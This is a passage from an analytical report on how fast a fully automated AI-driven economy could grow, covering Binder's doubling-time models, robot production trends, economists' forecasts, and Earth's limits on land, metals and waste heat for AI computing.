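These rates apply to an economy that already produces the fastest-growing mix of output, which the present one does not. Machinery is about 1% of US output but would be 17% in that mix, and construction would have to rise from 5% to 20%. Offices, shops and most consumer goods would shrink to almost nothing as a share of the total.

Binder modelled the shift from one mix to the other, assuming people keep consuming as much as they do now. Factories can double their output of machinery and metals within months because they make so little today. Power generation is the slowest of the key industries to grow because it is already large and each new power station takes a lot of equipment. It is also the best single measure of the economy's size, since every other industry uses energy.

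Energy output takes 2.4 years to double with wartime hours and no construction delays, or about four years with realistic delays. If the economy also consumes half of what it makes, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3, when growth is close to its long-run rate. Even with 30% saving and a one-year delay on every project, the first doubling takes less than seven years. Scrapping existing buildings and equipment for parts would save a few months at most, because people still need most of them and houses are of little use for making machine tools.

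Starting with a much smaller investment delays growth only modestly. In a simpler version of the model, investors put a fixed share of national output into a separate, fully automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. If they invest 13% a year, roughly what the United States now puts into buildings and equipment, the economy doubles in about five years. If they invest only 0.1%, it doubles in about twelve. Cutting the investment by a factor of 130 adds seven years because the automated sector doubles about once a year, and 130 is about seven doublings.

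Binder expects prices of physical goods to rise at first, as investors outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. Factory employment could even rise while the boom lasts. In the early years of an industrial explosion, industry would therefore compete with ordinary consumers for steel, copper and power, much as data centres do now.

### Old methods and short-lived machines

Firms chose today's methods to save on expensive labour, and robots would make labour cheap. Binder estimates that a robot and its computing would together cost about 8% of the wage of the worker it replaces. So he next asked how fast an automated economy could grow if it switched methods, but only to ones that already exist or that industry used in the past.

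The safest saving is to stop building for people. A mine with no human workers needs no canteen, payroll department, head office or truck cabs. In Binder's updated baseline, which includes construction delays, the growth rate is 0.68 a year. Cutting these things raises it to roughly 0.9.

Machines could also be built to cost less and wear out sooner. When growth is slow, it makes sense to buy a machine that lasts 30 years. But if the economy doubles every year, it grows about a billionfold in that time, so for most of its life the machine's output is a tiny share of the economy's. It is then better to spend less on each machine and build more of them now.

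Some old methods allow faster growth for a similar reason. Since 1947, American industry has replaced workers with equipment, which raises output per worker but also the amount of equipment that must be copied for the economy to double. The maximum self-reproduction rate, excluding labour, has more than halved in that time. A 1947 steel mill that employs fifty people may therefore be a better choice for robots than a 2017 mill that employs five, if it uses less machinery per ton of steel. Binder let his model choose among methods from five different years between 1947 and 2017 for 97 products similar enough to compare.

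The savings overlap, and some are much less certain than others. His overall estimate is a growth rate between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. If half of output is consumed, doubling takes eight to sixteen months. The calculation depends on comparing goods across seventy years of price changes, and on guesses about how flimsy a machine can be and still be useful. Still, it suggests that one year is not a hard limit on doubling time, even without new inventions.

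### The energy payback limit

To find out how fast growth could become with better technology, Binder looked at energy. Suppose a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and delivers 10 megajoules a day. Its energy payback time is ten days. If all its power goes into making more panels, the number of panels can grow by at most a tenth a day, which means doubling in about seven days. No improvement elsewhere in the economy can get around this limit:

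maximum growth rate = 1 ÷ energy payback time

In an all-electric version of the present US economy powered by solar farms, the power sector would take about 1.6 years to generate as much electricity as is needed to build it. That limits growth to 0.64 a year, or one doubling in 13 months. Machine-tool makers, by comparison, could replace their own capacity in about a month. Energy is therefore the tightest constraint in such an economy, but not the only one. In the present economy, which burns fossil fuels, making energy free would raise the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year.

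Most of the material in a solar panel protects it for decades outdoors. Binder designed one to last a single year. It is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick that machines unroll on the ground and fasten with steel staples. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a crystal that absorbs light so well that half a thousandth of a millimetre is enough. Batteries that turn iron to rust and back store power for the night, and aluminium cables carry it 1,000 kilometres. The whole system takes 10.4 days to generate as much energy as was used to make it.

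The factories that make the parts also take energy to build. When growth is slow, a factory spreads that energy over many years of output. When growth is fast, the average factory is very new and has made little, so each product carries more of the cost. If g is the growth rate per day, Binder's figures give:

10.4 × g + 154 × g² = 1

The first term is the energy in the panels, batteries and cables, and the second is the energy in the factories. The solution is a growth rate of about 5.4% a day. The table shows how far each addition lowers the limit.

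| What the limit includes | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|
| Panels, batteries and cables | 7 days |
| The same, plus time to process materials | 9 days |
| Panels, batteries, cables and factories, without delays | 13 days |
| All of these, with delays | 16 days |

Other versions, with or without batteries and with power used nearby or far away, double in 9 to 23 days. When Binder allows up to twelve days for transport and waiting between one step and the next, the range becomes roughly ten days to a month.

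Nobody has built such a system. Manufacturers do not yet make this type of perovskite cell in large quantities, and one of the battery's catalysts has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests, but the design needs it to last a year. The limit also covers only energy. Robots, vehicles and chips need longer supply chains, and Binder thinks it plausible that these would slow growth more than energy would. So "ten to 30 days" is the fastest growth that energy supply might allow after decades of engineering progress, not a forecast for the economy.

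Nanotechnology would face the same limit, because storing a night's power and sending it across a country takes about the same amount of material however small the machines are. Energy supply could double in several days only if the machines did everything on the spot, with no storage or long cables.

### Why delays matter more as growth speeds up

Suppose that new equipment would let an economy grow at rate a if it started work at once, but that it takes time L to build. The equipment entering service today comes from the output of an earlier, smaller economy. The growth rate g is then the solution of:

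g = a × e^(−g × L)

In a slow economy the difference is small, because output six months ago was nearly the same as today. In one that doubles every month, output six months ago was one sixty-fourth of the present level. Taking a construction time of six months, which is about the best that large factories now achieve, the formula gives:

| Doubling time without delay | Doubling time with a six-month delay |
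|---|---|
| 8 months | 12 months |
| 25 days | 3 months |
| 2.5 days | 6 weeks |

From the first row to the last, equipment becomes a hundred times as productive, but the economy grows only about eight times as fast. Better solar panels alone therefore can't bring doubling times down to two weeks. Builders would also have to finish whole factories in days or weeks, so Binder's fastest designs depend on light, simple plants close together, with robots working on them day and night.

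This problem also affects his estimate of 14 months for present methods, though less. That estimate assumes an average delay of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Because materials arrive gradually during construction, a six-month average means about a year of building. At the same wartime hours, an average delay of two years for buildings would lower the growth rate by about 40%, from 0.79 to 0.49 a year, before counting any delay in delivering equipment.

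### How fast robot production grows now

Denain and Rivière (2026) provide a check on these models in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI. They find that annual robot production doubles about every three years on average, with large differences between types of robot.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged | 81,000 | 10 months |
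| Factory arm | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drone | 16 million | 2.7 years |

The rapid growth in humanoid robots is poor evidence for an industrial explosion. It starts from a tiny base, and humanoids can't yet do much useful work, so most buyers want them for research or publicity. Four-legged robots are a better example of a young industry with real customers, because companies buy them for inspection and security.

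The first limit on growth is how long factories take to build. The fastest in China take six to nine months, and most there take ten to twelve. In Western countries two years or more is normal, although a company can convert an existing car plant in six to ten months. The next limit is the supply of gearboxes. A humanoid robot needs 20 to 40 precision gearboxes to turn the fast spin of its motors into strong, slow movement, and current suppliers make enough for at most about 500,000 humanoids a year.

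Denain and Rivière looked at wars to see how much a rush of demand could speed up production. American fighter production grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before the Second World War and 2.8 a year during it. Synthetic rubber production grew even faster, but the industry still took four years to build up from almost nothing. Across the cases most like robots, the yearly growth factor became 1.4 to 2.2 times as large. With a similar boost, production of factory arms, drones and wheeled robots would double every 10 to 16 months.

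If robots could do most manual jobs by the end of 2027, the authors think that production of 5 to 10 million humanoids a year would be plausible by the end of 2030. Making ten million a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas. Binder's model of the transition, which is based on economic tables rather than robot components such as gearboxes, projects a total of more than 20 million robots after about four years. The two methods give roughly similar results for the early growth, but neither tests whether production could keep doubling every year once robots also had to expand mines, power stations and chip factories.

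In the wartime cases, also, a few products boomed while most industry stayed the same size, so a factory could take steel and workers from other uses. An industrial explosion has to raise output of almost everything that goes into a machine, and there is no historical example of that happening in a year. However, Denain and Rivière assume that people manage and staff all the factories. Robots that helped build factories would shorten the waits, though only after the first few rounds of production, once enough of them were working.

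### Chips and the jobs robots can't do

Input-output tables use averages, which can hide a shortage of one essential part. One critic of Binder's series argued that advanced chips could be such a part, perhaps by the fourth doubling if not the first, because new chip factories take a long time to build. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, so the economy can make up for the delay by starting more factories earlier. But he had not studied chips in detail, and he accepted that the tables might hide the problem within a larger industry.

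In Binder's figures, making robots ten times as expensive and having AI workers need ten times as much compute lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years at present factory hours. That is a larger effect than he suggests when he writes that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect the growth rate. Carlsmith's range for the compute needed to match the brain extends to a hundred times the central value that Binder uses, so the cost of computing could slow growth more than Binder's worst case allows.

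Chips matter even more for the AI population than for industry as a whole. Robots could build power stations and steel mills every year with older, simpler chips, but AI workers need advanced ones.

Some jobs may also be hard to automate. Binder argues that this would slow growth less than it seems, since people freed from other work could do those jobs. If people were still necessary for one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers, and by then AI would probably have learned the remaining tasks. The arithmetic is sound, but the argument assumes that the freed workers have the right skills and live in the right places.

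He answers worries about slow adoption by saying that a few years' delay is minor when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable if the question is whether an industrial explosion will happen. But once AI software has begun to multiply, AI's power use will double, at the present pace, with each year spent waiting for robots and factories.

### Who would want so much more

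Another objection is that production serves consumers, and people need only so many goods. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times present physical output, which is enough demand for three or four doublings. After that, consumer demand is a weaker reason to expect growth, and the argument depends on governments and companies wanting to outgrow their rivals.

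Competition can strongly affect how much countries reinvest. Suppose two countries of equal size could each grow at 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything, but one reinvests only half. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the country that reinvests everything has twice the production of the other after two years. A country that feared its neighbour would therefore have a strong reason to reinvest more. AI companies are potential buyers too, since each new data centre needs power stations, cooling equipment and chips, and their demand grows with the AI population.

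If nobody felt this pressure, growth would be slower but still fast by historical standards. In the forum discussion of *The Industrial Explosion*, a co-author noted that people now reinvest only about 20% of output, and that doublings would take five times as long if they kept to that rate. A one-year doubling time would become five years. Binder's more detailed model gives a similar first doubling time for energy production, a little under six years, when 80% of output goes to consumption.

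Whether anyone will permit such growth is harder to model. Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is a podcast interview with Binder. A writer who reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". That is a fair criticism of his tables, which leave out planning laws, wars and elections. Binder argues that a ban in one place would move the factories next door, and that the temptation to build them would never go away. This political argument has less support than his calculations.

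### Why most economists expect far less

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of economists, staff of AI companies, policy researchers, forecasters with strong records and members of the public about US economic growth. The median forecast in every group was 2.5% a year, compared with the 2.0% that official and private forecasters typically expect over the medium term. At 2.5%, output doubles in 28 years.

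They also asked what would happen if AI progressed rapidly and by 2030 could outperform people at most cognitive and physical tasks, with robots able to help in any home or factory. Economists predicted that growth would then be 3.5% a year, or one doubling in 20 years. Their reasons for caution included slow adoption, an ageing population, government responses, infrastructure shortages and the decades that earlier technologies took to spread.

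*The AI Industrial Explosion* describes forecasts of slow growth as, in effect, predictions that full automation will not happen. The survey by Karger and colleagues does not quite fit that description, because it found that experts disagree mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive. Still, the survey's scenario described AI that could outperform people at most tasks, not AI and robots that do all of them, and it left respondents to judge how much of that capability anyone would use.

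Economists who model full automation get much larger numbers. Karger and colleagues cite one model in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year, fast enough to double in about four years. They also cite a review that gives even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can replace human labour broadly. At the low end, they cite an estimate that AI will add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term, because most of the tasks it can attempt are either low in value or ones it can't do reliably.

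*The Limits to Explosive Growth*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, argues that growth much faster than 3% a year should seem implausible because rich countries have struggled to sustain even that rate. Binder replies that rich countries depend on new ideas for growth because they can't manufacture workers, and that an economy that could manufacture them could grow with the ideas it already has. We can therefore learn little from the past two centuries about a fully automated economy, but a good deal about how slowly a partly automated one may become fully automated.

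The two sides also measure different things. Economists forecast GDP, which counts goods at their market prices, while Binder counts physical output. Binder expects prices to fall steeply once machines make everything, so GDP could grow much more slowly than the number of factories. But AI data centres need physical supplies of power and chips, whatever their price. If those supplies grow no faster than the 3.5% a year economists expect for the economy, AI can keep doubling its power use only by taking a growing share from everyone else.

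## How much energy, land and material could Earth supply?

As factories multiply, they need more land, more raw materials and more capacity to get rid of heat. The Earth ceiling is the level of power use at which land, materials or heat stops further growth on Earth. AI's power use is still far below that level, although data centres already strain some local grids.

### What data centres use now

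All data centres, including those that store files and run websites, used 485 terawatt-hours (485 billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That is an average of 55 gigawatts. The agency's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) puts world electricity use that year at 28,600 terawatt-hours, so data centres used about 1.7% of it.

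The agency expects data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of 108 gigawatts and about 3% of the world's electricity. It expects consumption at AI-focused data centres to triple in the five years to 2030, doubling about every three years. That is much slower than the yearly doubling in AI's power needs described earlier. It is also slower than the growth the agency has tracked by satellite. The capacity of data centres built for AI more than tripled in 18 months, doubling about every 11 months.

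Part of the difference arises because electricity use lags behind capacity. Operators fill a new building with servers gradually and often ask for a larger grid connection than they need at first. Electricity use at AI-focused data centres therefore grew by 50% in 2025, a doubling time of 20 months. The rest of the difference arises because the IEA expects growth to slow, given shortages of grid connections, power equipment and chips. It expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last at least until the end of 2027. It says growth could be faster after 2030, once new factories relieve these shortages. The April projection may have changed since, but probably not by much. *IEA* (Evans, 2026), an article for the climate website Carbon Brief, reports that the main scenarios in the agency's November outlook are close to last year's.

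The growth rate affects when AI would reach the Earth ceiling, but not how high the ceiling is. Going from 55 gigawatts to 1 petawatt takes 14 doublings, or 14 years at one doubling a year and about 45 years at the pace the IEA expects.

AI has become more efficient, but total energy use has not fallen so far. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. Replacing every conventional internet search with a simple AI text query would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under 1% of what data centres use. But generating video, reasoning at length or working as an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

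### Strain on grids and water

World averages hide local effects, because data centres cluster. Many are in the area served by PJM, which runs the grid for all or part of 13 eastern US states. *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues* (DiGangi, 2026) describes a study for Pennsylvania's utility regulator. In the study's worst case, PJM would run short of power on more than 13 days a year by 2030, over 100 times as often as its planning standard allows. Grid operators have several years to prevent this, but it shows how little spare capacity there is.

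Data centres can also disrupt the grid by disconnecting. Many switch to their own backup power when the grid's voltage dips, and if many do so at once, the grid suddenly has more power than it needs. Savalia (2026) reports in *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that data centres dropped 3 gigawatts of demand from PJM's grid within seconds in 2026, and expects rules requiring them to stay connected. Even in normal operation, an AI data centre's demand can repeatedly swing by more than half its rated capacity within a second, so operators are adding batteries to smooth it.

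The outlook for North America as a whole is less alarming. In its winter assessment, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets grid standards, expects demand to rise in 21 of its 23 regions (Skinner, *New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter*). Data centres are only one of the causes, and the supply outlook has improved. In an emergency, grid operators can seek authority to order data centres onto backup generators, which would leave more power for homes.

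Some developers are building gas plants on site to avoid waiting for a grid connection. The IEA thinks these plants could supply 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030, mostly in the United States. To be reliable, they need 30% to 70% more capacity than the demand they serve, and orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, so on-site generation may be no faster than waiting for the grid.

Cooling can also strain water supplies. Evaporating a kilogram of water carries away about 2.4 million joules, so a 1-gigawatt data centre cooled entirely by evaporation would lose about 36 million litres a day. That is roughly what 120,000 Americans use at home, and a heavy load for a dry district. Operators can avoid most of this loss by using sealed cooling loops and fans, which need more electricity, so water affects where and how companies build more than how much they can build. But evaporation could not cool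 AI at a much larger scale. Cooling 1 petawatt this way would take about 13,000 cubic kilometres of water a year, three times all the fresh water that people now withdraw from rivers, lakes and wells.

### How much land solar power would need

Binder's thin plastic solar panels give a simple way to calculate the land needed for much larger amounts of power. At a sunny site, sunlight averages about 200 watts per square metre over day, night and the seasons. His panels turn 25% of that into electricity, and dust, high temperatures and wiring leave 80% of the result:

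200 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 40 watts per square metre

A gigawatt therefore needs 25 square kilometres. The table shows the land needed at this rate for the four levels of power for which Binder also estimated materials. The lowest is close to the 19 terawatts that the world now uses across all forms of energy.

| Power | Land under panels | Share of all land | Comparable area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 terawatts | 450,000 km² | 0.3% | Sweden |
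| 100 terawatts | 2.5 million km² | 1.7% | Algeria |
| 1 petawatt | 25 million km² | 17% | North America |
| 6 petawatts | 150 million km² | 100% | All land |

Farmers grow crops on about 16 million square kilometres and graze animals on about 32 million. The Sahara covers about 9 million, enough land to generate 360 terawatts. Deserts could therefore power an AI economy that uses several times as much energy as the world does today, if long cables carried the power elsewhere or data centres were built nearby. An AI economy using 1 petawatt would need more land than all the world's crops.

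These areas are too small for computers that run day and night. The batteries in Binder's design return only about 55% of the energy they take in, and cables lose some more. Based on his figures, steady power would need about 35% more panel area if used where it is generated, and 50% more if used 1,000 kilometres away. All the world's land would then supply 4 to 4.5 petawatts instead of 6, and the real total would be lower still because Antarctica and Siberia are not sunny. Existing solar farms also leave gaps between rows of panels and average little more than 10 watts per square metre of site. With that layout, 18 terawatts would take four times as much land as the table shows.

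Data centres need much less space than the solar farms that power them. By 2027, according to the IEA, a rack of AI servers the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. If a 1-gigawatt campus covers 4 square kilometres, it uses 250 watts per square metre, so its solar farm must be at least six times as large. At that density, campuses for 18 terawatts of computers would cover about 72,000 square kilometres, a little more than the Republic of Ireland.

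Covering the oceans' 361 million square kilometres with solar panels would yield another 14 petawatts at 40 watts per square metre. But Binder's panels are a film stapled to the ground. A version for the open ocean would need floats, moorings and protection from salt and storms, all of which take material and energy. It would also shade the plankton that fish depend on. Even if engineers solved these problems, adding the oceans would increase the available area by a factor of 3.4, which is less than two doublings.

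Nuclear power avoids most of the land problem, since a large plant produces a gigawatt or more on a few square kilometres. Land therefore limits solar power but not energy in general. Actual supply would also depend on how quickly industry could grow to build either one, and on whether governments would legally release the land.

### Which metals run short

Binder compared the materials in his solar power system, including batteries and 1,000 kilometres of cable, with world reserves and resources. Reserves are known deposits that mines could extract profitably at present prices with present methods. Resources also include deposits that are too poor or too remote to mine profitably today, and sometimes ones that geologists only expect to find. Reserves can grow when prices rise or methods improve, so using up today's reserves would raise costs but would not exhaust Earth's supply.

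| Element, millions of tonnes | For 18 TW | For 100 TW | For 1 PW | For 6 PW | Reserves | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.06 | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18 | 0.19 at most | No figure |
| Iodine | 1.6 | 9.1 | 91 | 541 | 6.3 | At least 90,000 |
| Tin | 0.22 | 1.2 | 12 | 74 | 6 | No figure |
| Nickel | 4.7 | 26 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 | At least 350 |
| Copper | 16 | 88 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 | 1,500 |
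| Lead | 1.1 | 6.1 | 61 | 361 | 95 | At least 2,000 |
| Iron | 495 | 2,751 | 27,512 | 163,971 | 87,000 | At least 260,000 |

Caesium and iodine run short first, at 60 to 70 terawatts, or a little over three times present world energy use. Both go into the perovskite crystal that absorbs the light. Seawater holds enormous amounts of iodine, though extracting it would cost more. Caesium is harder to get from other sources, but Binder thinks panels without it should be possible. Ordinary silicon panels need neither element, but they take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, so a caesium shortage would slow growth rather than stop it.

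Demand for tin would exceed reserves at about 480 terawatts, and demand for nickel at about 540. Binder doesn't include nickel in his discussion of limits, although his design needs a lot of it for battery electrodes. Known nickel resources on land would be enough for about 1.4 petawatts. The Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a stretch of Pacific seabed, holds perhaps another 270 million tonnes of nickel in loose lumps of ore. Collecting them requires no drilling or blasting, but as of 2025 nobody had done it commercially.

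Binder's table suggests that copper supply would become a problem before panels covered most of the land. A 1-petawatt system, on 17% of the land, would use 90% of copper reserves, and a 1.7-petawatt system would use all the listed resources. Binder's conclusion that supply would not be a problem until panels covered most of the land holds only with a higher estimate of 5 to 6 billion tonnes, which includes undiscovered deposits. The rest of the economy needs copper too. Nearly all of the 800 million tonnes ever mined is still in use, so doubling today's stock of buildings and machines would take about 800 million more.

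Copper is also getting harder to extract. Ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% now. Each time that share halves, miners have to dig and crush twice as much rock for each tonne of metal. Below about 0.1%, copper atoms are locked inside ordinary rock rather than in separate grains that a mill can sort out, and freeing them is thought to take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

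Aluminium can replace copper in cables, motors and transformers. It makes up about 8% of Earth's crust, and an aluminium cable that carries the same current as a copper one has about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area but only half the weight. Most overhead power lines already use it. Motors and transformers wound with aluminium are about 1.3 times as large, which most factories could accept. Copper shortages would therefore make machines bulkier but would not by themselves stop growth.

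Metals that occur only alongside others are harder to supply. Dysprosium keeps the magnets in electric motors working at high temperatures, and robots contain many motors. Because dysprosium makes up a small part of rare-earth ores, miners may have to process 50 to 100 times as much material as the dysprosium they want. They could store the rest, or robot makers could use weaker magnets. Gold, which electronics makers use for contacts, may also be a problem. A reader of Binder's series calculated that producing today's output of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy.

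Binder finds, though, that poorer ore hardly slows the early doublings. He expects copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines to need two to three times as much equipment per tonne, and iron mines about one and a half times as much. These increases would lower his maximum growth rate of 0.79 a year by about 0.02, because metal mining is a small part of the economy.

The table counts the material in place at one time and leaves out losses from recycling. These could be large, because the panels and batteries last only a year and the whole system would need recycling that often. If 5% of the copper in a 1-petawatt system were lost each year, replacing it would take 44 million tonnes annually, nearly twice what the world's mines now produce. Replacing 5% of the iodine would use up most of today's reserves in a single year. Longer-lived panels would reduce these losses but take more energy to build,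 so a system designed at first to grow as fast as possible would need a different design as it approached the limits of supply.

### Oil, gas and coal

Industry could run out of oil well before it ran out of metal. Binder estimates that the world had extracted 1,572 billion barrels by 2024 and could recover about 1,500 billion more. Roughly a third of the oil used so far, about 500 billion barrels, went into making today's buildings, roads and machines.

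Quadrupling today's stock would mean building three more like it, which at 500 billion barrels each would take all the remaining oil, even if nobody used any for other purposes. Binder estimates that each additional stock would use up 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, because cars, ships and chemical plants would use oil in the meantime. On those figures, the oil would run out when the stock was only two and a half to three times today's size.

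Gas would last longer than oil. People have extracted about 16% of the recoverable total, and Binder expects shortages only when the economy is eight to ten times its present size. Coal would last longer still, since recoverable resources exceed 10,000 billion tonnes. Some factories already turn gas or coal into liquid fuel, so running out of oil would not have to stop growth.

Climate limits the use of fossil fuels more tightly than supply does. By rough arithmetic, the carbon dioxide from burning coal traps as much heat within half a year as the burning released, and much of the gas stays in the air for centuries. An economy that grew many times over on coal would overheat the planet long before it ran out of coal. Large-scale growth on Earth therefore depends on solar or nuclear power, or on power sent from space.

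### How much heat Earth can shed

A computer turns almost all its electricity into heat. Motors and lamps eventually do the same, as friction and absorbed light warm their surroundings. Earth can get rid of this heat only by radiating it into space as infrared light, and a warmer surface radiates more. If people add heat, the planet warms until the extra radiation balances the extra heat.

Earth's surface is 510 million square kilometres, so 1 petawatt of added heat is an average of about 2 watts per square metre:

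10^15 watts ÷ (5.1 × 10^14 square metres) ≈ 2 watts per square metre

Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 4 watts per square metre and, by the usual central estimate, eventually warms the planet by about 3 °C. A petawatt of heat spread over Earth's surface is about 2 watts per square metre, so it would eventually warm the planet by around 1.5 °C.

That figure can be derived from basic physics. Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre and radiates the same amount, as a blackbody at 255 kelvin (−18 °C) would. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so for small changes the percentage rise in temperature is a quarter of the percentage rise in radiation. Adding 2 watts to 240 is a 0.8% increase, which raises the temperature by 0.2% of 255 kelvin, or about half a degree. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting ice exposes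 darker ground and sea. These effects roughly triple the warming.

| Heat added | Average over Earth's surface | Eventual warming |
|---|---|---|
| 18 terawatts | 0.04 W/m² | 0.03 °C |
| 100 terawatts | 0.2 W/m² | 0.15 °C |
| 1 petawatt | 2 W/m² | 1.5 °C |
| 6 petawatts | 12 W/m² | About 9 °C |

The last row is only a rough guide, since nobody knows whether the climate would respond in proportion to such a large change. All of this would add to greenhouse warming, which Evans reports is on course to reach at least 2.4 °C this century. The heat would also be concentrated where the machines were. A campus that uses 250 watts per square metre releases more heat than it receives from sunlight on average.

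Warming would lag behind fast growth in heat release because oceans take a long time to heat up. In a simple model where only the top 70 metres of the sea warms and heat release doubles every year, the planet would be only about a third of a degree warmer when the load reached 1 petawatt, with more than a degree of warming still to come. People who waited to see dangerous warming before limiting the heat would therefore act several doublings too late. An advantage of waste heat over carbon dioxide is that it stops when the machines stop.

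### Why the energy source matters

A nuclear plant turns about a third of its heat into electricity and releases the rest into rivers, the sea or the air. Each watt that reaches a data centre therefore adds about 3 watts of heat to Earth, including the watt that the chips give off. This energy would otherwise have stayed in the uranium. Coal plants add about as much heat directly and also emit carbon dioxide. Fusion plants that boil water to drive turbines would have the same heat problem.

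Satellites could also collect sunlight and beam it down as microwaves. Most of that sunlight would otherwise have missed Earth, so beaming it down would also add heat. If the receiver turns 80% of the beam into electricity, each watt of electricity used adds 1.25 watts of heat. Running the chips in orbit would keep this heat away from Earth.

Solar panels on the ground use sunlight that would have reached Earth anyway. They add heat mainly because they are darker than whatever they cover, so they reflect less sunlight back to space. Pale desert sand reflects about 35% of the light and a panel about 10%. Under 200 watts of sunlight per square metre, each square metre of panel absorbs 50 watts more than the sand would and delivers 40 watts of electricity, which is 1.25 watts of added heat per watt delivered. Cropland reflects about 20%, so a panel there absorbs only 20 watts more, or half a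 watt per watt delivered. Dark seawater reflects less than a panel, so floating panels would add almost no heat.

These solar figures are somewhat too high because clouds and air would have stopped part of the reflected light from leaving. However, they also leave out the extra panels needed for storage and long cables, a third to a half more, which would raise the figures. Panels add the most heat on the sunniest and emptiest land, so solar power in deserts adds less heat than nuclear power, but the heat is still a problem.

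### Is heat the hardest limit?

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Carl Shulman argues that heat is the hardest limit on Earth to engineer around, and that it would eventually force industry to move off the planet. There is little need for computer chips to be on Earth. Billions of AI researchers could run in orbit and send down their results, such as designs for new drugs.

The comparison with land and metals supports him. Companies can replace copper with aluminium, or solar farms with reactors, but no substitute exists for radiating heat to space. More efficient chips would let more AI workers run below the ceiling without raising it.

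In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) use simple models of Earth-like planets whose energy use grows exponentially. They find that at about 1% growth a year, such a planet would lose its liquid water within roughly 1,000 years, whether its energy came from a star, nuclear power or fossil fuels. Growth of 1% a year doubles energy use about every 70 years, so 1,000 years is about 14 doublings. If energy use doubled every year, the same growth would take about 14 years.

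Their result concerns when a planet becomes uninhabitable, but serious damage comes much sooner. One petawatt is less than six doublings from today's 19 terawatts. Unlike other sources, solar panels on the ground are limited by the light that falls on them, so an economy that kept doubling would eventually outgrow them and have to bring in energy from elsewhere, all of which would become added heat.

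Engineers could raise the ceiling by reflecting more sunlight. Cancelling 1 petawatt of heat would require cutting the sunlight that reaches Earth by about 0.8%, perhaps with fine particles high in the atmosphere, or whitening enough ground to reflect the same amount. A desert solar farm could offset its own heat if its owners brightened a similar area nearby. Shulman's claim is too strong if it means that nothing can be done. But particles would also change rainfall, someone would have to keep replacing them, and the amount of reflection would have to double each time the heat did. Such measures might allow a few more doublings.

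### Where the ceiling lies

The limit on Earth's energy supply depends on how much warming people accept, so no physical law fixes it at a particular number. The table shows how much electricity each source could supply before its heat alone warmed the planet by 0.5 °C or 1.5 °C. The figures are illustrative calculations, and the solar rows leave out storage.

| Source | Heat added per watt used | Supply at 0.5 °C | Supply at 1.5 °C |
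|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | 3 W | 110 terawatts | 330 terawatts |
| Power beamed from space | 1.25 W | 270 terawatts | 800 terawatts |
| Solar panels on pale desert | 1.25 W | 270 terawatts | 800 terawatts |
| Solar panels on cropland or pasture | 0.5 W | 660 terawatts | 2 petawatts |

The largest figure, 2 petawatts, is impractical because it would take about 50 million square kilometres, slightly more than all the world's farmland. Even 800 terawatts in deserts would take more than twice the area of the Sahara. A reasonable range for the ceiling is therefore 100 terawatts to 1 petawatt, or about 5 to 50 times what the world now uses. At 100 terawatts, land and heat would be manageable, but some metals would need substitutes. At 1 petawatt, land, heat and metals would all be severe problems.

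That range could support a very large AI population. At 1,500 watts per worker, the central estimate for today's chips, 100 terawatts would run about 67 billion AI workers and 1 petawatt would run about 670 billion, more than 80 for every person alive. Better chips and software could multiply those numbers many times without producing more heat.

These limits differ by a factor of ten, or about 3.3 doublings. If AI's power use keeps doubling every year, it would reach the most generous limit only a little more than three years after the most cautious one.

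## Can computers launched from Earth relieve the pressure first?

A computer in orbit needs no land and draws no power from any grid. An orbital data centre is a satellite, or a group of satellites, that carries AI chips, solar panels to power them and radiators to cool them. Requests and answers travel by radio or laser. Companies can build these satellites on Earth, so orbital data centres could start to take on some of AI's growth long before there are mines or factories in space.

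### Sunlight with almost no night

Most satellites in low orbit circle Earth about 15 times a day and spend roughly 40% of their time in its shadow. A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit stays above the line between day and night, so it is almost always in sunlight. In *To Boldly Go*, an analysis from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, Nishball, Myana and Holbrook (2026) estimate that it spends at most 35 minutes a day in shadow.

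Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (May 2026) estimates that a panel in this orbit generates three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on Earth. By its figures, a 1-gigawatt data centre needs about 8 square kilometres of panels in orbit, compared with 25 on the ground for Binder's plastic film. If the ground site is off-grid and uses only solar power, batteries for nights and cloudy weeks make up 69% of the cost of its power supply.

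### Cooling without air

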